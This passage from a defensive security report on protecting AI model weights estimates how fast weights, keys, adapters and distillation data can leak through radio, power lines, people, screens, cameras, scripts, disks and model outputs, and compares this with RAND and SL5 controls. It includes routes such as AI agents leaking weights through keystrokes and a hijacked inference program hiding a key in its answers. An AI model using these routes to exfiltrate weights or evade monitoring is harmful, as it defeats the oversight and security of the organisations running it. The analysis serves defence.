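B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and SNR is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. The defender can reduce SNR by shielding the equipment, which weakens the signal, or by jamming, which adds noise. Reducing C to zero would require removing the signal completely, but reducing it to 1,000 bits per second over a range of 1 gigahertz requires noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. For comparison, MIRI notes that some existing metal enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion at many frequencies.

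Leaks through power cables can still add up to a large total. Commercial filters block high frequencies but let through a band of several kilohertz. MIRI calculates that a 10-kilohertz band, with a signal a hundred times as strong as the noise, could carry about 67,000 bits per second. A group of eight server racks with 64 such cables could leak 4.3 million bits per second, enough to send an uncompressed terabyte in about three weeks. MIRI proposes injecting noise that only the inspectors can subtract from their own measurements. It estimates that this would cut the leak to tens of bits per second for each cable and a few thousand at most for all 64 together.

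MIRI estimates that components for the whole defence would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, excluding guards and inspections. The figures come from three weeks of research, and MIRI says someone should build and attack a prototype before anyone trusts the design.

Part of the argument does not apply to a company worried about theft. MIRI's adversary has signed an agreement and loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once, whereas a thief may not care about being discovered after all the weights have left. But the company controls its own building and can choose its hardware, so it has less reason than MIRI's inspectors to expect transmitters in every server.

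It cannot ignore these channels, though, because some need no special transmitter. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall, four times the limit of 25,000. If an attacker could keep a receiver close to the machines, a company that cut every network cable but did nothing about radio could still lose a compressed terabyte in about three months.

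MIRI supports its tolerance with the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. At 5,000 bits per second, leaking the uncompressed weights would take more than three years, but compressing them by a factor of ten would cut that to about 130 days. A one-terabyte checkpoint compressed by the same factor would take five years to leak at that rate. To protect the smaller model for a year, the company would need a limit of about 1,800 bits per second. On a site that holds models of several sizes, the limit should therefore be based on the smallest one worth protecting.

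## Leaks through people, keyboards and screens

An egress limit covers the network, and shielding covers radio and power cables, but neither stops a researcher at a "weights" terminal from getting data out in person. The researcher could remember it, write it down, retype it on another machine, read it aloud, photograph the screen, print it or carry out a storage device. Remembering, writing, typing and speaking are slow because a person has to handle every bit. Cameras, printers and storage devices avoid that limit because a machine does the copying.

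### How fast people can copy

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. They base this on how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task. For a typist, they count which key is pressed but not how hard.

An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or 2 per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the rate is:

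2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

People also take in information slowly, so slow fingers do not explain the result. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Another record holder memorised the order of a pack of cards at 18 bits per second.

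Weights are much less predictable than English. If a thief wrote them in an alphabet of 64 symbols, each character could carry 6 bits, and a typist who sustained 10 characters per second would transmit 60 bits per second. But Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when the characters are random.

Speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025).

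The main criticism, from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, is that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think accounts for most of the information a person handles (*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model*, 2026). Sauerbrei still called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, 2025).

This dispute hardly affects the threat to a checkpoint, because leaking weights by hand is a deliberate task in which the researcher has to read and reproduce particular symbols. The muscle corrections that keep the researcher upright may involve a lot of information, but none of it is about the weights.

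A person with photographic memory could leak more information. Zheng and Meister discuss one report of a person who seemed to memorise images of 100 × 100 random dots after viewing each for two minutes, a rate of nearly 100 bits per second. They doubt the report because no supporting reports followed and people with such a memory ought to win every memory contest.

### Nine megabytes a year

Suppose a researcher does nothing but copy weights at 10 bits per second, for 8 hours a day on 250 days a year:

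10 × 3,600 × 8 × 250 = 72 million bits = 9 megabytes

A one-terabyte checkpoint would take about 110,000 working years. The table repeats the sum for other human rates.

| Activity | Bits per second | Megabytes per working year | Working years for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits, at record speed | 4.9 | 4.4 | 230,000 |
| Typing English | 10 | 9 | 110,000 |
| Speaking, counted by words | 13 | 12 | 85,000 |
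| Speaking, counted by sounds | 39 | 35 | 28,000 |
| Recognising objects, the highest rate Zheng and Meister list | 50 | 45 | 22,000 |

The memory record overstates how fast someone can leak data by memorizing it, because it leaves out the time the contestant needed to write down the answer. The record was 1,467 binary digits, or 183 bytes, so a thief would have to repeat the feat more than five billion times to remove a terabyte.

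If the thief could first compress the checkpoint tenfold, a thousand people typing full time would still need 11 years to leak it. The company can therefore tolerate this route for the checkpoint, even if the estimate of 10 bits per second is several times too low.

### When a machine does the copying

The estimate applies to people using ordinary equipment normally. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that existing measurements come from a natural body, a natural output channel and a fixed interface. They measure how fast a person can make choices, which may have little to do with how much data those choices move. Someone who presses a key to start a copying program has made one choice, and the program may then copy the whole terabyte.

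A Trojan horse in the researcher's evaluation job, or a program the researcher wrote, could draw the weights on the screen as a series of patterns while a phone films them. The largest standard QR code holds 2,953 bytes. Showing ten a second would send about 236,000 bits per second, so a terabyte would take 13 months. Published screen-to-camera systems send roughly a hundred thousand to ten million bits per second. At the highest rate, a terabyte would take about nine days.

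Even taking still photographs of a screen copies data much faster than typing. A screen with 10,000 characters, each representing 4 bits, shows 40,000 bits. A researcher who photographed a new screen every five seconds would copy 8,000 bits per second, 800 times the typist's rate.

A program that receives the screen's contents directly does not need a camera. Companies sometimes let staff work through a remote desktop, which sends them a picture of the screen but does not let them download files. A high-definition picture has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, normally with 24 bits of colour each. If the connection reproduces every pixel exactly, one screenshot carries about 50 million bits. At one screenshot per second, sending a terabyte would take less than two days. Many remote desktops compress the picture and lose some detail, but the sender could encode data in larger blocks of colour that survive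 compression.

Keyboards are slower than screens, but a script can type much faster than a person. Suppose one workstation shows a "weights" window beside a "general" window, and the company relies on retyping being too slow to leak the checkpoint. A script that types 1,000 characters per second into the "general" window, at 6 bits per character, sends 6,000 bits per second. The "general" session receives this as very fast typing.

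An AI agent that uses the workstation as a person would, by looking at the screen and pressing keys, does not have a person's limits either. If it writes 100 tokens per second from a vocabulary of about 130,000, each token can carry up to 17 bits, so the agent could send up to 1,700 bits per second. Fifteen such agents working around the clock could reach the 25,000 bits per second needed to leak a terabyte of data in a year after tenfold compression. An agent that could write and run a script could have the script do the copying.

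The table compares these methods, assuming that each runs day and night.

| Method | Bits per second | One terabyte | After tenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent retyping text | 1,700 | 150 years | 15 years |
| Script typing 1,000 characters a second | 6,000 | 42 years | 4 years |
| Photograph of text every five seconds | 8,000 | 32 years | 3 years |
| Ten QR codes a second | 236,000 | 13 months | 39 days |
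| Fast screen-to-camera system | 10 million | 9 days | 22 hours |
| Exact screenshot every second | 50 million | 45 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Copying to a disk at 100 megabytes a second | 800 million | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |

Printing is also fast, but someone has to carry the paper. A page printed at 200 dots per inch over 7.5 × 10 inches can hold 3 million bits. A compressed checkpoint would fill about 270,000 pages, which weigh over a tonne. A modest limit on printing would therefore stop someone from printing a whole checkpoint, provided the printer enforced it.

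Arguments that a channel is too slow to matter don't apply to a disk that someone carries out of the building. Once a one-terabyte disk is full, carrying it out takes a few minutes, whatever the network's egress limit. If it takes ten minutes, the transfer rate is about 13 billion bits per second.

### Limits on screens

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which introduced the five security levels, makes two proposals that rely on people being slow. Both belong to Security Level 3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

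One proposal lets researchers run any code on the weights inside an isolated room and see unlimited output. The room has no network connection, and guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. RAND says this relies on memory, paper and other non-digital means carrying little data, and warns that it may become harder to ensure that people are not carrying digital technology. This is a serious weakness because the output is unlimited and one hidden camera could record millions of bits per second.

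RAND's other proposal limits the output. Researchers may again run any code, but the server returns at most, for example, 400 kilobytes per hour, or about 890 bits per second. RAND reasons that a researcher cannot read more than about 100 bits per second, coincidentally the same figure that the Orange Book based on old terminals. Zheng and Meister's figures for reading are lower, at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the cap leaves plenty of room for text, though less for detailed charts.

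A cap like this still works if someone smuggles in a camera, because the camera cannot record more about the weights than the server has sent to the screen. At 400 kilobytes per hour, copying a terabyte would take 285 years, or 28 years if the data were compressed tenfold. But the company has to apply the cap before the data reaches the terminal, and it has to limit the combined output of all terminals, because 29 of them running nonstop at that rate would exceed 25,000 bits per second.

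Total output needs a limit because individual quotas add up. Under RAND's more generous alternative, each approved researcher could receive a monthly quota of 1 gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts. An attacker who controlled all 50 could extract a terabyte of weights in 20 months, or in 2 months after tenfold compression. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. It gives 1% of the weights per year as an example of a suitable limit on total output. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes a year, which is less than the 12 gigabytes a single researcher's quota would allow.

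At Security Level 4, which is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers, RAND wants hardware to enforce the bandwidth limit on all continuous connections. Its example limit is 5% of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, this is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 12,700 bits per second. At that rate, stealing a copy compressed tenfold would take two years.

### Limits on automated input

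The company could also limit typing speed. If hardware between the keyboard and the workstation passed at most 20 characters a second, it would not slow even an expert typist, but a script using 64 symbols could send only 120 bits a second. The limit would have to cover every way of entering text, including pasting and remote control, or the script would use an unlimited one.

Under such a limit, the company doesn't have to tell people from AI agents, but it still has to count the agents. An agent held to 10 bits per second could work around the clock and send about 39 megabytes a year. Together, 2,500 such agents would reach 25,000 bits per second. A company might run more than 2,500 agents even if it employs far fewer researchers.

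Neither RAND nor the SL5 Standard proposes a limit on typing speed. RAND recommends disabling USB ports for unapproved devices, which would block a plugged-in gadget that imitates a keyboard but not a script already running on the workstation.

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, restricts the sending program instead. It prohibits interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves and requires all code to pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs there. Under these rules, a researcher could not sit at a terminal and write a program that turns weights into QR codes. An attacker would have to get such a program through testing and signing, perhaps hidden in a tool that draws charts.

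### People and devices in the room

If the company does not limit what a screen can show, it has to keep cameras away from it. RAND's measures for this become stricter at each level:

- At Level 4, nobody may bring a phone, laptop or other digital device into or near the place that holds the weights. Staff remove cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts from the machines, and remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Outsiders must not be able to see the machines through a window.
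- At Level 5, nobody may work with the system alone, even with authorisation. Staff also inspect every device on the isolated network frequently, for example once a week, looking for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for similar measures in Red Zones, their term for the hardened areas that must contain every system with network access to the protected information. They ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing in these zones, and generally prohibit windows. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. The rules also apply to remote offices on the protected network, so a researcher could not open a remote desktop at home, where nobody could check for a camera or a script.

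Two people in a room may not notice a button-sized camera, and they may be working together. These measures also do little about an AI agent on an approved workstation, because it needs no camera. Thiergart and colleagues include no control on what screens show or how fast they change. Their hardware cap on data leaving a Weight Enclave would limit what reaches a screen outside it, but not what a screen inside can display.

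Controls designed for other secrets could fill part of this gap. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers how to protect the methods behind AI models, which can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Its measures include controls on screen capture and copying to the clipboard, secure printing with as few paper copies as possible, and searches of people leaving secure workspaces. The controls on screen capture matter most for a checkpoint, because screenshots are the fastest of the screen methods in the table.

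### Disks need separate rules

Companies sometimes have a legitimate reason to move large files on disks. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, for example, requires encrypted disks for transfers above its network cap. A thief who stole such a disk would also need the key, which is small enough to copy by hand. The draft includes no controls from the media-protection family in NIST's catalogue, but it covers only measures that take years to prepare and expects organisations to add most controls from existing high-security standards.

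For Level 5, RAND says that removing anything from the isolated network, including paper, should be rare and require review and approval by several people. The data must be encrypted. The media should be easy to destroy and hold at most a hundredth of the weights, and RAND suggests optical discs. For a one-terabyte model, each disc could hold up to 10 gigabytes, so a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes would need ten discs.

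RAND also limits the total leaving the network to 50 gigabytes a month, across all forms of communication. That limit alone would not protect a one-terabyte checkpoint, since a copy compressed tenfold could leave in two months. Over a year, it allows twelve times as much as RAND's own 5% example would allow over network connections. For a model of this size, the protection depends on the reviewers, who would have to recognise weights disguised as experimental results.

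## Small secrets kept beside large checkpoints

A bandwidth limit that relies on the size of a checkpoint protects only the checkpoint. The same machines usually hold smaller things an attacker would want, such as encryption keys, training code and adapters (small files that change how a model behaves). At a total of 25,000 bits per second, which keeps a one-terabyte model safe for a year, a 256-bit key would leak in a hundredth of a second.

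### Keys to a stolen file

Even the Orange Book's lowest figure is too fast for a key:

256 / 0.1 = 2,560 seconds ≈ 43 minutes

The keys in Gligor's 1993 example expired after an eight-hour session, but a key to a checkpoint stays valuable for as long as the model does, provided the attacker can also get the encrypted file.

Getting that file may be easy. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a guide to running models inside protected hardware, says that a company may keep encrypted weights at a lower security level than the place where it decrypts them, for example in cloud storage. This is reasonable because nobody can read the file without the key, but in the running example it amounts to labelling the encrypted checkpoint "general". An attacker could then copy the terabyte over an ordinary network connection and use the covert channel only for the key, which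 is about 31 billion times smaller.

The attacker does not need every bit of the key either. If 128 of the 256 bits stay unknown, searching for them is still hopeless, so the company might allow 128 bits to leak over the model's useful life. For one year that gives:

128 / (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 0.000004 bits per second

This is about one bit every three days, and far too slow for anyone to confirm by measurement.

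Companies commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the data key. Replacing the second key is quick, but the old data key still decrypts a stolen copy of the weights. To make that copy useless, the company must re-encrypt the whole checkpoint under a new data key and destroy the old key before too much of the old key has leaked. Doing this every day would raise the limit to about 0.0015 bits per second.

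### Keeping keys in hardware

It is better to keep the key where ordinary programs cannot read it. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware hides even from the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which code it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an enclave gets a data key from a separate key service:

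1. The enclave sends the service an attestation that contains a temporary public key.
2. The service checks that the enclave is running approved code.
3. The service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
4. The enclave recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

A Trojan horse in the researcher's evaluation job, which runs outside the enclave, never has the data key and so cannot leak it. A good key service also never releases its own keys. The attacker then needs permission to use the service rather than a key, and a covert channel such as a full inode table cannot transmit that permission.

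An attacker can still get permission to decrypt the weights by stealing another small secret, such as the password to an administrator account. In one of the guide's examples, someone takes over a company's administrator account with a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights and edits the key service's policy to allow themselves to decrypt them.

To avoid this risk, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest running the key service either on its own machine, which is hard to build securely, or inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. RAND requires keys to be isolated this way at Security Levels 4 and 5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the service and, for especially risky models, keeping the service offline until a server needs to load the weights.

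The program inside the enclave still has the key, which it needs to decrypt the weights. The hardware reduces the number of programs that could leak the key, perhaps to one, and the company then depends on that program to keep the key secret.

### Code, settings and findings

A megabyte of training code would leak in just over five minutes at 25,000 bits per second. The hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much each training step changes the weights, might fill 10 kilobytes and leak in about three seconds. A person could also copy the code by hand. A fast typist entering 10 characters per second could retype a megabyte in 28 hours, and few attackers would want all of it.

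A research finding can be even shorter. Whether a certain training method works is a single bit, and the researcher who ran the experiment will remember the answer. As Van Vleck remarked, a spy can always memorise a secret, so no limit on machines will stop the researcher from leaking this one.

The SL5 Standard treats these assets separately from weights. Thiergart and colleagues include research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable models in their list of things to protect, but their hardware cap applies only to the Weight Enclaves. The main protection for code in the wider research network is that the network has no outside connection. In the draft, the choice of building rules depends on whether an organisation wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of methods.

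### Adapters and weight differences

Companies often make a new model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing base model a little further. An attacker who already has the base model needs only the difference between the two to reconstruct the new model.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the difference may be as large as the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it much smaller. A model consists mostly of large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

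W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA uses 2.5 million numbers at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32 for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters. At two bytes per number, those adapters take up about 5 and 160 megabytes. A 100-megabyte adapter would leak in about 9 hours at 25,000 bits per second.

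Researchers have since found that much smaller differences can be enough. In 2025 John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab showed that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method called TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which W has the strongest effect. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices in the model can share, so a single number can be enough to record the whole difference between the original and trained models.

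The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers, and tested it on six problem sets. The last column of the table gives the time to leak each update at the Orange Book's lowest bandwidth figure, assuming two bytes per number.

| Numbers trained | Size | Average score | Time at 0.1 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.3% | – |
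| 13 | 26 bytes | 50.1% | 35 minutes |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 53.2% | 8.7 hours |
| 100,352 | 201 kilobytes | 54.6% | 6 months |
| All 7.6 billion | 15 gigabytes | 55.2% | 39,000 years |

Training just 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, less than an encryption key, produced about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. The exact share is uncertain because the scores for no training and full training come from another group's experiments. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Morris and colleagues report the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored about 91%, a gain of either 15 points or about 3.

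Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already had the mathematical knowledge and that the 26-byte update mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Reinforcement learning also provides little information per attempt. A reward of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so training on 7,500 problems with four answers each, repeated three times, could provide at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. When the team trained the model to imitate written solutions, an update of 13 numbers raised its score on GSM8K to only 83%, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times as large. A company that teaches a model new facts should therefore expect a larger difference from the base model.

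Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, and the team notes that Qwen may have been trained on similar problems. All the tests were in mathematics. But larger models needed fewer numbers to get close to their best score, which is bad news for a company with a very large base model.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, in 2,098 training runs. They replaced the usual reinforcement learning with a search that tries different values and scores the answers. With up to four numbers, the search matched or beat reinforcement learning while using about 30% of the computation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to describe what a model has learned in a form short enough to prove limits on the model's errors.

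Some tiny updates are less valuable to steal because searching for them takes little compute. An attacker with the base model and suitable problems could find four good numbers without stealing anything. The update is worth stealing mainly when the company trained it on private data or with a private way of scoring answers.

A difference is useless without the base model. The attacker needs the original weights to compute the U, Σ and V that the 13 numbers depend on, and BA is only a correction to a matrix in the base. If the base is the company's own secret checkpoint, its size still protects the adapter, but if the base is an open model or one the attacker has already stolen, the attacker needs only the adapter. A company that keeps fine-tuning the same base may therefore, after losing one version, lose every later one through a leak of very little data.

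### Small models

Companies also keep small models, including cheaper versions of their large ones and filters that screen requests for misuse. A model with a billion parameters at one byte each fills a gigabyte, which would leak in under four days at 25,000 bits per second, or in about nine hours if compressed tenfold. Small models are usually less capable, so losing one may matter less. A filter is an exception, because an attacker with a copy can test requests against it without the company seeing, and find ones that get past.

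### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but a competitor can also do it by buying access to the stronger model and collecting its answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and reported that, when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

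Later campaigns were larger. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says that one distillation case involved the company's most capable models at the time, Fable or Mythos.

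The answers take up much less space than the weights. At 2 kilobytes each, the average message size in Rinberg and colleagues' example, 16 million answers would fill 32 gigabytes and could pass through a limit of 25,000 bits per second in about four months. An egress limit that protects a checkpoint for a year therefore does not prevent distillation, even for a model that only the company's own staff can use. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly list outputs as an asset to protect.

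It is harder to establish how close the copies come to the original models. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and say that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that distillation greatly reduces the time and cost of training a frontier model. Anthropic writes in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that the resulting models "approach the capability frontier".

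Both sources are on the side of the companies that lost the data, and the advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither had been released by then. The accused companies also have their own data and methods, so it is hard to tell from a model's strength how much copying contributed to it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* called this the core question on the day of Anthropic's first accusation. There is much better evidence for the scale of copying than for its effect.

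Labels cannot stop distillation, because the company sends these answers out on purpose. Limits on each account do little either, because the 16 million exchanges come to fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic had more success by changing what customers can see. In October 2026 it said early evidence showed that distillers collected about 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the reduction to restrictions on access to Claude's intermediate reasoning.

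### A separate limit for each asset

A company can set a different limit for each label, since labels exist to treat different data differently. Moskowitz and Kang meant their small message criterion to vary with the data too. The company could tolerate 25,000 bits per second from programs labelled "weights" and almost nothing from programs labelled "keys".

If no program needs both the keys and the weights, the company can give keys their own compartment, which a "weights" program cannot read, and run the key service on a separate machine. A fast covert channel from the evaluation job would then carry weights but no keys. Code and adapters in storage can be separated in the same way, but each new label needs its own separation, which adds to the cost.

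A bandwidth limit set to protect model weights fails when the same process also handles a small secret. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, one enclave program decrypts the weights, loads the model and answers customers. If an attacker takes over that program while it still has the decryption key, a channel too slow to leak the weights can still leak the key. At one bit per word, the program could hide a 256-bit key in 256 words of ordinary text. Even at Rinberg and colleagues' tightest estimate for checked answers, just over 0.02 bits per token, it would need about 26 answers of 500 tokens. A process that handles several secrets therefore needs a limit low enough to protect the smallest one.

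The company could have a small loading program decrypt the weights, pass them to the model server and erase the key. The server could not work out the key from the weights, even with the encrypted file for comparison, because modern ciphers resist this attack. But the loader would still need strict isolation. Decrypting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, during which a channel of 0.1 bits per second could carry 100 bits, enough to leak the whole key over three loads.

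A chip that decrypts weights with a key no program can read would solve this problem. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to store keys securely and decrypt data only inside the chip, but current products do not meet this standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on an enclave in the server's main processor, and manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Existing designs also do not prevent an attacker from causing a leak by combining several permitted operations.

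Some work cannot be divided. A training job needs its code, its settings and the weights together, and a server that applies a private adapter to an open model has to hold that adapter. For these jobs the company must either meet the stricter limit or prevent low programs from sharing hardware with them, and control what the jobs may send out.

The table uses the checkpoint formula to give a limit for each asset. The useful lives are illustrative. The calculation assumes that an attacker can compress weights and the larger adapter tenfold and text and code fourfold, but can't compress a key or a 13-number update. The limit for the key leaves 128 bits unknown. Each limit covers all channels from every process that can read the asset. The first four limits are below 0.1 bits per second, where the Orange Book recommends no action.

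| Asset | Size | Useful life | Highest tolerable total rate, in bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key to an encrypted checkpoint that the attacker has copied | 256 bits | 1 year | 0.000004 |
| 13-number update to a base model that the attacker has | 26 bytes | 6 months | 0.00001 |
| Training settings | 10 kilobytes | 2 years | 0.0003 |
| Training code | 1 megabyte | 2 years | 0.03 |
| LoRA adapter for a base model that the attacker has | 100 megabytes | 6 months | 5 |
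| Small model | 1 gigabyte | 1 year | 25 |
| 16 million answers for distillation | 32 gigabytes | 6 months | 4,000 |
| Checkpoint | 1 terabyte | 1 year | 25,000 |
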